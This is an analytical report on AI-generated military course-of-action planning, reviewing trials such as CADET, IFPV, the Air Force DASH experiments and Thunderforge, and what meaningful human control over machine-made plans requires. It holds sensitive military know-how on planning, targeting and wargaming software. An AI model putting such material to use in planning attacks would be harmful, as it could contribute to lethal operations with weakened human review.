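The attackers must follow their plan exactly, while the defenders can adapt. To control the defenders, Huang and colleagues trained a small language model on movements recorded in the same simulation. It predicts where the aircraft will go and directs fire accordingly. During training, mistakes about bombers counted more than mistakes about fighters, so that the defenders would concentrate on the bombers, which mattered most.

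### What IFPV's gains mean

The paper reports that IFPV improved mission success by 19.4% and reduced cost by 41.7%. The comparison is with a single language model that writes the whole plan in one step. Both figures are relative changes, and both come from tests against a simpler opponent without the predictive model. Other tests used the predictive opponent and compared IFPV with general-purpose language models:

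| Planner | Opponent | Success rate | Average aircraft lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, one step | Simple | 72% | 2.28 |
| IFPV | Simple | 86% | 1.33 |
| IFPV | Predictive | 61% | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Predictive | 49% | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Predictive | 49% | 1.36 |
| GLM-5 | Predictive | 13% | 2.25 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | Predictive | 3% | 2.29 |

In 100 missions against the simple opponent, IFPV would succeed 14 more times than the single model and lose 95 fewer aircraft (the "cost" measure). The paper specifies 100 simulation runs. If each success rate comes from 100 independent runs, chance alone would produce a gap this large only 1 to 2% of the time. But repeated runs of one plan mainly measure luck in the simulated battle and don't show how much a planner's output varies from one request to the next.

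IFPV lost fewer aircraft against the predictive opponent than against the simple one, which is surprising if the predictive one is tougher. The two experiments probably used different scenarios, so comparing rows across them would be a mistake. The general-purpose models range from 3% to 49%, a wider gap than IFPV's lead over the best of them. All of these models were available by spring 2026, and a newer one might match IFPV without any extra agents.

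Adding agents did not help in every combination. Removing Analyst lowered success against the simple opponent from 86% to 77%, and removing Planner lowered it to 73%. Removing Pathfinder lowered it to 65%, below the 72% for a single model. Good routes evidently mattered a lot in this scenario, where the main danger was flying through air defenses.

Simulation can show that one planner beats another under the same rules against the same opponent, but it cannot give the chance of success in a real attack, because even a small change to the simulated opponent can reverse a result. One of IFPV's plans succeeded 62% of the time against defenders without a predictive model and 53% against defenders with the specially trained model. It succeeded 90% of the time against defenders whose model was trained in the ordinary way, possibly because decoys fooled them. An officer shown only the 90% figure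 would think the plan nearly certain to work.

Huang and colleagues also report that their predictive opponent stopped plans 31.8% more often than a traditional one. It is not clear how this figure follows from the published tables. For plans by four general-purpose models, the average failure rate rises from 66.2% against the traditional opponent to 71.5% against the predictive one, a relative increase of 8%. For seven sample plans, the increase is about 39%. How hard the test is therefore depends heavily on which plans are used.

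The paper also compares rankings of seven plans by a language model that read them, by human experts and by the simulation. The experts agreed with the simulation except that they reversed the top two. The language model ranked the same plan first as the simulation did but placed four of the others differently. This suggests that reading a plan is a useful first filter, though seven plans are too few to show how useful. The simulation's own rules also determine which plan counts as best, so its ranking is not a neutral standard.

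### How the parts could fit together

IFPV receives a ready-made description of the battlefield, which a headquarters would first have to build. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, a proposal from South Korea, covers the whole process from order to recommendation. A language model would read the higher headquarters' order and extract the tasks, purpose and constraints. Other programs would combine maps, weather, images and reports into a picture of the ground and the enemy. The system would then generate several friendly concepts, wargame them against the most likely enemy course of action, and recommend one with its estimated losses and chance of success.

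Some of the enemy positions in that picture would be guesses. Suppose enemy doctrine puts artillery behind high ground, and scouts have found two of three batteries. The system would shift the doctrinal layout to fit the hills and estimate where the third battery is. The map would show observed units in solid lines and estimated ones in dashed lines. Later steps have to keep this distinction, because if the wargame treats the guessed battery as a fact, a concept could win by avoiding guns that aren't there.

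The proposal calls mission analysis the stage that demands the most precision, because a mistake there affects every later stage. Errors can also accumulate. If five stages each had a 90% chance of being right (an invented figure), and each depended on the one before, the whole chain would be right only 59% of the time. The paper presents a design but no trial, so it contains no measured error rates. The design also tests concepts mainly against the most likely enemy action, and a concept that does well against that action may fail badly against the second most likely one.

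### Rules and language models compared

| | Rule-based planner | Language-model planner |
|---|---|---|
| **Coverage** | Tasks and reactions for which someone wrote a rule | Almost anything a user can describe, including concepts nobody listed |
| **Traceability** | Each entry comes from a rule that a specialist can inspect | The model can give a reason, but the reason may not be what produced the entry |
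| **Repeatability** | The same input normally gives the same plan | The same request can give different plans |
| **Typical errors** | Missing tasks, or a faulty rule that affects every plan | Impossible movements, units with two jobs at once, invented facts in convincing prose |

Wider coverage matters most when the situation is unusual. If a flood has washed away the forest track, someone has to change CADET's map data or write a rule, while a language model can take account of a sentence about the flood. But a user can't easily find out what the language model can handle, whereas CADET at least has a list of task classes that shows this.

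COA-GPT's scores varied even though StarCraft II is mostly deterministic. Goecks and Waytowich attribute the spread to differences among the concepts the model generated from the same information. Johansson and Riihonen (2025) report similar variation in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*. They asked Microsoft Copilot which military documents it could summarize, and on another day it gave additional suggestions for no apparent reason. Copilot used GPT-4 Turbo at the time, so this is weak evidence of how stable newer models are.

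Variation in a language model's output is useful when a commander is looking for options, but it makes the effect of a changed input harder to see. If an officer raises the enemy's strength from 0.80 to 1.00 and the new plan sends the brigade down another road, the cause may be the stronger enemy or just random variation in the model's output. Saving the approved concept and using deterministic software to work out the details would avoid much of this confusion.

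### Letting a model propose and a solver check

A hybrid planner uses a language model to propose a plan and conventional software to check it. The checker may search for a valid timetable, simulate the battle, or apply simple rules, as IFPV's Validator does. This division of work makes the model's wide coverage more important and its arithmetic less so.

The crossroads example from the section on scheduling shows a problem with this arrangement. If the scheduler reports that the forest route makes the next task 15 minutes late, the model could switch to the exposed village route or shorten the required gap between the two tasks. Either change would fix the schedule, but the commander may have wanted the forest for surprise and the gap for safety. A person therefore has to decide which limits the model may change, and the system needs a record of those decisions.

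A checker also finds only the faults its rules cover. Without a rule about damage to structures, it would approve the earlier plan, in which shelling brought down the bridge.

Failure is also hard to interpret. If the checker rejects ten of a model's attempts in a row, a feasible plan may still exist. The system could then run a planner that, like the extended version of Graphplan, reports when no valid plan exists.

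Simulation is often the slowest check. DARPA wants simplified, physics-based models that can evaluate courses of action 100,000 times faster than real time. At that speed, a 24-hour battle would take less than a second to simulate, and a planner could test thousands of concepts in an hour. As with FOX-GA's coarse wargame, the developers must decide how much accuracy to give up for speed.

### Thunderforge and other systems in use

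Thunderforge is the best-known US project for planning with language models. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, announced a prototype contract for it in March 2025, as DefenseScoop (2025) reported. Scale AI leads the work and provides the agents. Anduril contributes Lattice, its software for combining sensor data, and Microsoft contributes language-model technology. The first users were the US commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific.

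According to the contract announcement quoted by MeriTalk, AI agents "simulate wargaming and planning scenarios and refine proposed courses of action". This could mean improving concepts that people have written as well as generating new ones. Defense One (2025) reports that the intended uses are campaign development, theater-wide resource allocation and strategic assessment. These are far larger problems than a brigade's attack, and COA-GPT's results with 16 units provide little evidence about them.

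Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) reported in May that the Indo-Pacific command was about to use Thunderforge in Pacific Sentry, a headquarters exercise in which staffs plan against a simulated enemy. Bob Stephenson, the command's director of requirements and resources, described using a language model to assess courses of action. He hoped it would later help the command follow how a fight was going.

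Other military AI systems do related jobs. The Maven Smart System combines data from many sources, and CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* estimates that it has roughly 80,000 users, extrapolating from a reported 20,000 in May 2025. That estimate does not measure how many people, if any, use it to generate concepts. The U.S. Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* describes a tool used to test ideas and force designs in a two-week wargame in March 2026 with more than 150 participants. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, covers a system closer to targeting software.

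Public evidence about Thunderforge's performance comes mainly from publicity by its contractor, Scale AI. *Media Monitor* (2026) relays a Breaking Defense item about a Scale AI e-book. According to the item, an unnamed "leading defense research organization" found that planning teams completed mission analysis 36% faster, with output at least as good as that of control groups. An advertisement for the e-book, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, applies the same figure to strategic and operational planning as a whole.

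The difference matters because mission analysis is only one of the seven steps in the Army's process. If a staff spends three of its eight planning hours on mission analysis, cutting that step by 36% saves about 65 minutes, or 13.5% of the total. The 36% figure also doesn't measure whether the teams chose better concepts, since they would not yet have developed any.

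## How machine-made plans compare with those of human staffs

Software can produce a plan much faster than a staff can. Whether the plan is as good is harder to establish, partly because a plan can be good in four different ways. For the attack on the bridge, they are:

- Feasible: the battalions can get into position on time with the fuel and shells they have.
- Complete: the plan includes the supporting tasks, such as scouting, refueling and evacuating the wounded.
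- Approved by experts: experienced officers who read the plan consider it sound.
- Successful when carried out: the division gets across the river.

The earlier plan in which shelling brought down the bridge was feasible, and a colonel in a hurry might have approved it. A sound plan can also fail through bad luck, so a single battle is weak evidence of a plan's quality.

The main evidence comes from two trials of CADET, one with disguised plans and one as part of the ICCES tool chain, and from two newer sources. One is the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of experiments that began in 2025. The other is an Army brigade's exercise in April 2026. They measured different things:

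| Trial | Human comparison | Measure of quality | Closest meaning of "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADET's blind test | Plans by staffs in Army exercises | Officers' grades for correctness and completeness | Approved by experts |
| ICCES | Officers working by hand | Share of entries edited; estimated duration and losses | Approved by its users |
| DASH-1 to DASH-3 | Crews without the software | Share of valid answers | Feasible |
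| Brigade exercise, 2026 | None | Whether the defense held against a live opponent | Successful |

None of these trials compared the outcomes of carrying out a staff's plan and a machine's plan for the same mission. The RAID tests came closer, because the commander fought some simulated battles with a staff's help and others with RAID's, but RAID gave advice during a battle and did not write the plan beforehand.

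### CADET's blind test

While building CADET's knowledge base, Kott and colleagues interviewed officers who disagreed about automated planning. Some considered tactical planning more art than science and dismissed any attempt to automate it. Some thought a tool would greatly help inexperienced planners. Others expected its plans to be simplistic and easy for an enemy to predict. The developers responded with a test in which officers graded plans without knowing how they were made.

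CADET's developers tested it on five brigade attacks from recent Army exercises. For each attack, they had the original sketch and the synchronization matrix that a staff had written by hand. They gave CADET the same concept, and it produced its own matrix. A retired Army officer then edited the result, changing or deleting no more than 2 to 3% of the entries. The developers did not adapt CADET's stored rules to these scenarios, which makes the test more demanding than a demonstration on prepared examples.

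Every matrix appeared in both a machine style, with consistent terms and correct spelling, and a human style, with inconsistent abbreviations and spelling mistakes. The developers deliberately added these inconsistencies and mistakes to CADET's plans. Five scenarios, two sources and two styles made 20 packages, each with a sketch, a statement and a matrix.

The nine judges were majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels from the Army and Marines, most of them on active duty. Each graded four packages, each from a different scenario, for a total of 36 gradings. They gave one grade from 1 to 10 for correctness and feasibility and another for completeness and thoroughness. They also compared the plan with those they usually saw. The instructions defined a grade of 5 as typical quality in Army practice.

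CADET's plans earned an average of 4.2 and the staffs' plans 4.4, with a standard deviation of about 2. The averages by style were:

| | Human style | Machine style |
|---|---|---|
| Staffs' plans | 3.9 | about 4.9 |
| CADET's plans | about 4.0 | 4.4 |

The two approximate figures come from the overall averages and assume that all four groups had the same number of grades. On that assumption, plans in machine style scored about 0.7 points higher than plans in human style, more than three times the gap between the staffs' plans and CADET's. The difference may be due to chance, but tidy presentation could have affected the grades more than the source of the plan did.

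Even disguised, CADET's matrices were visibly larger and more detailed than the staffs'. Some judges strongly disliked this. Their comments suggest they thought officers had made the plans by hand and wasted time on excessive detail. Kott and colleagues suggest that showing less detail, which software could do automatically, might raise the grades.

### What 36 gradings can establish

Kott and colleagues call the difference of 0.2 points statistically insignificant and conclude that CADET saves time "without loss of quality". But statistical insignificance means only that chance could easily have produced the difference, and a small test can fail to detect even a large one.

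If the 36 gradings were independent and evenly split, each side had 18. The standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary by chance, is then:

2 × √(1/18 + 1/18) ≈ 0.67

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 1.3 points, so CADET's true average could be from 1.5 points below the staffs' to 1.1 points above. If the staffs' true average were one point higher, a test of this size would detect the difference only about one time in three. The developers would have needed about 246 gradings, or 62 judges with four packages each, to reduce the margin to half a point.

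These calculations are approximate, because a strict judge would give low grades to all four packages. The overall averages also combine correctness and completeness, so a tool that scored 6 for completeness and 2.4 for correctness would average 4.2, even though no brigade would want to use its plans.

Both averages are below 5, even though the staffs' plans were examples of Army practice. The judges may have been strict, and a matrix may also look worse to a reader who missed the discussion behind it.

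CADET and the staff started from the same human concept in each scenario, so the test compared only the detailed planning. In a few cases, the developers could not find the original statement of the concept and reconstructed it from the sketch and the staff's finished matrix. This may have helped both sides, because the new statement was bound to fit the staff's plan and may have given CADET some of the staff's decisions.

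The test did not address the officers' concern that an enemy could predict CADET's plans. Testing this would require someone to play the enemy, study several of CADET's plans and try to predict the next one.

### How much time CADET saved

The developers report that a detailed plan took 16 person-hours by hand and 0.4 with CADET. Nearly all of the time with CADET went to an officer's review and editing. These figures make CADET 40 times faster, but Kott and colleagues describe the gain as "almost two orders of magnitude", or nearly 100 times.

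The 16 person-hours are an estimate, because the developers had no record of how long the five staffs had worked. People who had taken part in or observed similar exercises suggested four or five officers for three to four hours, or 12 to 20 person-hours. At that range, CADET was 30 to 50 times faster. If two officers also needed half an hour to enter the concept, as in the earlier example, the 40-fold gain would drop to about 11-fold.

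Person-hours also differ from the time a commander waits. Four or five officers sharing the work finish in three to four hours, whereas one person with CADET finishes in 24 minutes, so the commander gets the plan 7.5 to 10 times sooner. The brigade at the bridge had eight hours for all its planning, and with CADET it could work out all three of its concepts in 72 minutes.

### Officers using CADET themselves

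According to Rasch and colleagues, the eight officers who tried ICCES had 11 to 23 years of service and no technical background. They trained together for four hours on the first day and then formed two groups of four. On the second day, one group planned an operation by hand while the other used ICCES. On the third day, the groups swapped methods and planned a similar operation. Both times, each group had to deliver three sketches and statements and one synchronization matrix.

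Kott and colleagues later described the same experiment as having two teams of eight officers, one for each method, and did not mention the swap. Rasch and colleagues' account is more reliable here because it is the original report and describes the procedure day by day.

The officers edited only 10 to 15% of the entries in CADET's matrix, which would be 50 to 75 entries in a plan of 500. Rasch and colleagues infer that the officers agreed with nearly all the rest. But they also report that the officers had trouble understanding the matrix, partly because it was so large. The officers may have left some entries alone because they could not follow them, so the share of unedited entries is an upper limit on how much they agreed with.

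In the blind test, the retired officer changed at most 3% of the entries in about 20 minutes. The ICCES officers changed several times as many. They may have been stricter or taken more time, or CADET may have handled their scenarios less well. If the difference came mainly from strictness or time, the blind test's low editing rate would reflect a lenient or quick review more than a good plan.

Rasch and colleagues suggest that a matrix works well as shorthand for one's own thinking but poorly for presenting someone else's. Officers who have argued over a plan for three hours know why the guns move at 05:30 and need the matrix cell only as a reminder, but when CADET produces the plan, the cell is all they have to go on. The experimenters concluded that a tool like ICCES needed to show the plan as an animation.

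Plans from both methods led to similar estimates of mission duration and friendly losses. This is weak evidence that the plans were equally good, because CADET's developers had already adjusted its loss formulas to match officers' judgment.

Observers recorded how long the groups took, but Rasch and colleagues give no times. They say only that the tools could shorten course of action analysis by several hours. They do not claim statistical validity because they had too few runs, the groups may have differed in personality, and by the third day each group had experience of working together. The swap was a sensible precaution because every officer used both methods, but it still produced only two runs of each.

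Rasch and colleagues also found no sign that the tools made the plans less imaginative. They attribute this to the officers drawing the concept themselves, with no limits on what they could draw. The finding therefore does not apply to software that proposes the concept.

### DASH-1

The DASH trials tested newer software on shorter tasks. Most participants were air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. A "course of action" in these trials was much smaller than a brigade's and could be a single strike with its supporting aircraft.

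The first trial, in spring 2025, tested tools for deciding which actions are possible, permissible and desirable in response to something on the battlefield. Such an action could be an attack, a rescue or a delivery of supplies. Four companies and a military coding team built the tools during the two-week event. Crews first worked through a scenario without the tools and then through a similar one with them.

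*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official account, reports that average decision time fell "seven-fold". The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the crews alone and produced three times as many valid solutions. Its errors were "on par with human error".

Part of the improvement may have come from practice, because the crews used the tools only in the second round. The ICCES experimenters reduced this problem by having one group start with the tools and the other without them. It is also unclear whether "on par" means the same number of errors or the same error rate. If a crew gets 2 of 10 answers wrong, software with the same error rate would get 6 of 30 wrong.

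### DASH-2

In the second trial, in summer 2025, the task was to choose a weapon system to destroy an identified target. This is closer to targeting than to planning a brigade's attack. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) relays figures from Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project:

| | Crews | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Options produced | 3 | 10 |
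| Total time | 16 minutes | about 8 seconds |
| Time per option | 320 seconds | 0.8 seconds |

The software was therefore 400 times faster per option, but only 120 times faster overall. Neither ratio includes the time needed to check the options. If an officer spent two minutes checking each of the software's ten options, the whole process would take just over 20 minutes, longer than the crew needed to write its three.

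Claude said that the software's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". According to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, one of Claude's examples was a weapon with an infrared sensor proposed for use in cloudy weather. The weapon exists, has the range and suits the target, so the option looks reasonable to anyone who overlooks the clouds. Claude blamed the two-week development period, which left too little time to build in all the checks.

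The official release, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Henley, 2025), is more positive and describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". It adds that changing one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations in one case from 70% to more than 90%.

Both accounts can be true. Suppose 70% of options are valid whether people or software produce them. If a crew produces three options, about two would be valid and one bad. If the software produces ten, about seven would be valid and three bad. The officer would have more valid options to choose from, but also more mistakes to find.

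Faulty plans become a bigger problem as tools generate more options. Henley reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, about 90 of those 300 would be faulty. Nobody could read all 300 during a fight, so the quality of the few top-ranked options would matter much more than the average quality.

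### DASH-3 and the 97% figure

In the third trial, in September 2025, crews from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom had to work out how to carry out tasks such as an airstrike or the protection of a drifting Navy ship. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley's official account, reports that the best tool's courses of action were viable and tactically valid 97% of the time, compared with 48% for the crews. The crews typically took around 19 minutes, while the software took less than a minute.

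Henley also says the software is up to 90% faster. A 90% reduction from 19 minutes would leave almost two minutes, so the two speed figures probably measure different things, such as the software's running time and the time until a crew had an answer.

John Ohlund, the Air Force colonel who directed the work, explained the experiment's conditions in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. Several of those conditions favored the software.

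The organizers chose problems outside the crews' normal training. Most participants knew air operations, but the scenario also involved ships, electronic warfare and other fields. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years of training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews had one hour and worked with unclassified stand-ins for their usual networks and data. The organizers also put them under pressure on purpose. The 48% therefore comes from people doing unfamiliar work under stress, which can happen in war but is not how a staff normally plans.

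The crews and the software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including spreadsheets of how likely each missile or jammer was to work. Crew members forgot or misremembered some of it. The company behind the best tool had reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so that its software could use them. If a headquarters had to do this preparation during an operation, it would count as planning time, just as entering the concept does for CADET.

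The software's figure is also for the best of six companies' tools, while the crews' figure describes typical performance. Picking the best result after a trial makes the software look better than it is. If six tools all had a true validity of 80% and each produced 30 plans, the luckiest would score about 89% on average. Luck of this size cannot explain the gap between 48% and 97%, so the best tool almost certainly did better than the crews on these problems. But a headquarters that bought one of the other five, whose scores the Air Force did not publish, might see a much smaller gain, or none.

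A valid plan can also be incomplete, for example if it lacks a refueling aircraft for the return flight. Ashley Nguyen, a lieutenant who took part, described some of the software's outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Those plans may have been valid but incomplete, or Nguyen may have used a weaker tool than the one that scored 97%.

The trial also did not establish whether the tools had overcome the weather problem from DASH-2. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so people added its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Ohlund said the team observed no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant outputs. The tools worked from a fixed set of data that people had checked, which is a well-known way to reduce hallucinations.

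Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for developing an executable plan. If all 13 took equally long, cutting the time for this step by 95% would shorten the whole process by about 7%. Ohlund said that none of the six tools was ready for planning staffs to use in operations.

The three trials used different tasks, and the crews' own accuracy probably fell when the problems became unfamiliar. The shift from errors on par with people to far fewer errors is therefore not good evidence that the software steadily improved. To measure progress, researchers could give new tools and experienced crews the problems from an earlier trial.

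### Air Force trials in 2026

In May 2026, the Air Force combined the decisions from the first three trials in one experiment, called MASH. Each run linked three tools from different developers. The first recommended what to do about a target, the second ranked the available weapons and other means, and the third added the support each option needed. A mistake by the first tool can cause errors in the other two, and testing each tool separately would not reveal this.

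The published evidence on MASH is mostly about speed. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley quotes Captain Adam Sochia, whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier. With the tool, it could complete five or six in that time. This is one officer's impression, and the team had also had a week's practice. The organizers also saw more and better courses of action in the second week, after the developers had changed the tools in response to the crews' comments.

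Ohlund told DefenseScoop that data analysis was still under way and that early trends showed a significant gain in speed. His statement included no error rate for the individual tools or for the chain.

Another DASH trial followed in July 2026, with a Space Force officer leading the crew. The U.S. Air Force says its tools automate recommendations for action against targets and generate rapid courses of action. Henley's official account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, published that September, credits the teams of people and software with speeding up operations. Assessment software measured runs with and without the companies' tools, but the account gives no comparative figures.

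Ohlund also said the experiments were moving toward ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. These are harder to score, as is the choice between the forest and the ridge.

One way around this difficulty is to play out the decisions against an opponent. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) reported in October on plans for Marines and other service members to fight an AI-controlled opponent in simulations with drone swarms and carrier strike groups. Such a contest measures who wins rather than what a judge thinks of the plan. But a side could win through quick reactions during the battle, so the result would not isolate the quality of its original plan.

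### Why one brigade wrote its own courses of action

The 3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team of the 101st Airborne Division spent a year introducing language models into its staff work. Each staff section had its own assistant, adapted to military doctrine. In April 2026, the brigade used the assistants in a ten-day exercise against a live opposing force at Fort Polk, Louisiana.

According to Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning*, the brigade's commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, found the models useful for analyzing the mission and preparing orders. The brigade could send its battalions a warning order, which gives early notice of a mission, less than half an hour after receiving the division's order. The battalions finished their part 72 hours early, so they could place all the planned obstacles, rehearse, and then add more obstacles. The models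 also helped process more than 25,000 reports from drones and other sources, or about 100 an hour.

Another brigade-level account, published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, describes a similar division of labor. AI was most valuable for clerical jobs that required little conceptual judgment, such as finding tasks, limits and deadlines in a long order. It was faster and made fewer errors than people doing this by hand, although people still had to interpret and check the output. That brigade sent out a complete warning order within an hour.

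Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a student experiment that also involved mission analysis. Fourteen students did the analysis by standard methods, while two others built AI agents to do it on Palantir's software. If both teams had finished at the same time, the pair would have used one-seventh of the labor. But the time spent building the agents also counts, unless a staff can reuse them for the next mission.

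Bell's staff did not use AI to develop courses of action because Bell believed that language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space" and that this work needs a skilled staff. The brigade was willing to use AI to test courses of action that people had written.

The defense held, despite three simulated chemical attacks and an attempt to breach it with robots. This was the only one of these trials in which a force carried out its plan against a live opponent. However, people had chosen the course of action, and no other brigade fought the same battle without AI. The result therefore supports the claim that faster orders can give units more time to prepare, but it does not show how well a machine-made plan would have done.

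Bell's view does not necessarily conflict with DASH-3, where software developed better courses of action than people did, because the tools and problems were different. In DASH-3, companies built software for a particular decision and supplied it with organized data on weapons and their chances of success. Bell was talking about language models, which mainly work from text. Aircraft move in three dimensions, but a flight path over a known area is still easier to calculate than a defense that depends on hills and tree lines.

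From a description of an observation post on a hill 210 meters high, 3 km from a road at 150 meters, a language model may infer that the post overlooks the road. But a ridge 190 meters high halfway between them would block the view, because the line of sight at that point is only 180 meters high. Mapping software can calculate this almost instantly, and a language model that uses such software would avoid the mistake if it ran the check. Bell's objection therefore applies most strongly to a language model without such software.

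The human staffs also differed. Bell had an experienced staff doing work it had trained for, whereas the DASH-3 crews had to solve unfamiliar problems quickly. The same tool could outperform an inexperienced crew but not a skilled staff, so even a good tool might have had little to add to the brigade's own courses of action.

Bell's view is also a professional judgment, since the brigade did not publish a comparison of its own courses of action with a model's. It concerns the tools available to the brigade in spring 2026, and newer models may handle terrain better. The brigade could test this by giving the same order to its staff and to a current model with access to mapping software, then having the opposing force fight against each plan several times in simulation.

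## What human control over a plan consists of

Colonel Bell's brigade controlled its plan by writing the course of action itself. A staff that uses CADET writes only the concept and leaves nearly everything else to the program, so much of its control depends on what it does with the result. People can control a machine-made plan in five ways:

| Act | Example from the attack on the bridge | What the act does not cover |
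|---|---|---|
| **Setting the concept** | The commander chooses the forest route and states that the division must be able to cross | Most units, times and supplies |
| **Accepting a marked risk** | The tool highlights that 2nd Battalion will be 15 minutes late, and the commander goes ahead anyway | Risks the tool did not mark |
| **Editing** | An officer moves the artillery fire away from the bridge | Entries the officer did not examine |
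| **Approving** | The commander signs the order at 14:00 | Possibly everything the commander did not read |
| **Stopping or changing execution** | The commander holds 2nd Battalion back because the enemy's tanks have moved early | Whatever has already happened |

A commander who chooses the forest route but never looks at the details has decided the purpose and general method of the attack, but may still sign an order that destroys the bridge.

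CADET highlights violations without resolving them, so it relies heavily on people accepting the risks it marks. Kott and colleagues imagine a user who looks at a violation and accepts the risk "in order to achieve my objective". This is a real decision, because the officer knows what could go wrong and weighs it against the aim. But nobody can accept a risk that CADET does not mark, such as the shelling's damage to the bridge.

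Stopping a plan takes time too. If an order takes ten minutes to reach the guns, a commander who notices the danger to the bridge at 05:55 cannot prevent the first shells at 06:00.

### What "in the loop" and "meaningful human control" require

A human is "in the loop" if a process cannot continue until a person acts. A human is "on the loop" if the process continues by itself while a person watches and can step in. Neither phrase specifies how much the person has to know. If a program displays 500 entries and waits for someone to press "approve", a human is in the loop even if that person reads none of them.

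"Meaningful human control" is a more demanding standard. The campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013, and governments have not agreed on a definition. Most versions require a person to understand what a system will do, have time to judge it and be able to prevent it. Applied to plans, the three phrases require roughly the following:

| Act | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Meaningful human control |
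|---|---|---|---|
| **Setting the concept** | No | No | A person must at least understand and adopt it |
| **Accepting marked risks** | Only if the software waits for an answer | No | Yes, for serious risks |
| **Editing** | No | No | A person must be able to edit the plan or have it redone |
| **Approving** | Yes, if approval is the step at which the software waits | No | Yes, with enough time and information |
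| **Stopping or changing execution** | No | Yes | Yes, as long as stopping is still possible |

Officials often use "in the loop" to mean something closer to the last column. After DASH-2, Major General Claude told Breaking Defense that a human would have to stay in the loop to make sure the options were viable and to make the decision. Those are separate jobs, because checking whether a missile's sensor works in cloud takes technical knowledge, while deciding whether to fire it also takes authority and a judgment of the attack's value.

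### "A person approves the plan, therefore a person decides"

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, gave a common reassurance in a March 2026 post: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026). According to Sharma's *Human-in-the-loop Dilemmas*, some scholars take a similar position on Gospel, an Israeli system that recommends targets, classifying it as a decision-support tool because commanders make the final decision.

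Applied to a plan, the argument is:

1. No plan becomes an order until a person approves it.
2. Whoever approves a plan decides what is in it.
3. Therefore, a person decides what is in every order.

The first step is a rule that an army can enforce. The second is true only if the person has enough time to examine the plan, understands it, has the skill to find its errors and is free to refuse it. Without these conditions, the signature still shows who authorized the plan, which matters for legal responsibility, but not that anyone chose its contents.

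Software can also weaken human control by limiting the options a commander considers. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* argues that a human may formally authorize force after the system has shaped how the decision is framed. If software shows the brigade's commander three versions of the forest attack, the commander may choose one without ever considering the ridge.

### Is there enough time?

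In CADET's blind test, a retired officer spent about 20 minutes reviewing and editing each plan. A large CADET plan has 500 tasks, so the same 20 minutes would allow 2.4 seconds per task. That is barely enough time to read "1st Battalion attacks along the road, 06:00 to 08:00", and too little to check it against a map.

An experienced officer would not spend equal time on every entry, because many are routine and several may describe one movement. But the officer can find some errors only by comparing two entries, such as when a fuel convoy and an artillery unit use the same road at the same time. A plan with 500 entries has 124,750 possible pairs. Software can check many of these pairs, but only for the kinds of conflict someone has told it to look for.

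Human review is even harder with tools that generate many options. Henley describes a DASH-2 tool that produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour. If 70% were valid, about 1,800 would be bad. Checking all 6,000 at two minutes each would take 200 hours. In practice, a crew would look at perhaps the top 20, and the software would reject the other 5,980 without human review, including any good options among them.

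How long people spend reviewing each target is disputed in the best-known case, Israel's use of Lavender, a system that searches databases of suspected combatants. Lacey (2026), in *Humanity’s Last Order*, repeats reports that Israeli commanders had only 20 seconds to decide on each target Lavender identified. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, consider the early reports of decisions within seconds probably wrong, and attribute the way Israel used the system to the confidence levels its commanders accepted. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that critics of US targeting raised the general worry about too little time for human checks at a Washington hearing in September 2026.

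For a brigade's plan, the shortage of review time is partly a choice. Detailed planning by hand took about 16 person-hours. If a staff using CADET spent four person-hours on review, it would have almost 29 seconds for each of 500 tasks and still save three-quarters of the labor. An army that uses all the saved time to issue orders sooner, or to do the same work with fewer people, can't also spend it on review.

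### Do the reviewers understand the plan?

Even the experienced officers in the ICCES trial struggled to read CADET's synchronization matrix, which was very large and showed conclusions without the reasoning behind them.

CADET's interface let a user click on a cell to see which unit would do the task and where. It also showed each unit's losses and supplies over time. In one published example, an officer can see at a glance that a unit's fuel falls from 64% to 42%. But these displays mostly show what the plan contains. An officer who wonders why the guns move at 05:30 needs to know which later task depends on the move, and what would happen if they left at 06:00.

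Inspecting the partial plan after each batch could also have helped, but users soon stopped doing it. Users can sensibly stop checking every step of a tool that keeps working, but a few trials reveal only common faults. If a faulty rule affects one plan in 50, a user who carefully checks three plans has a 94% chance of missing it. The published minefield rule that fails to order shells when only ammunition is low could easily escape notice because most plans wouldn't trigger the fault.

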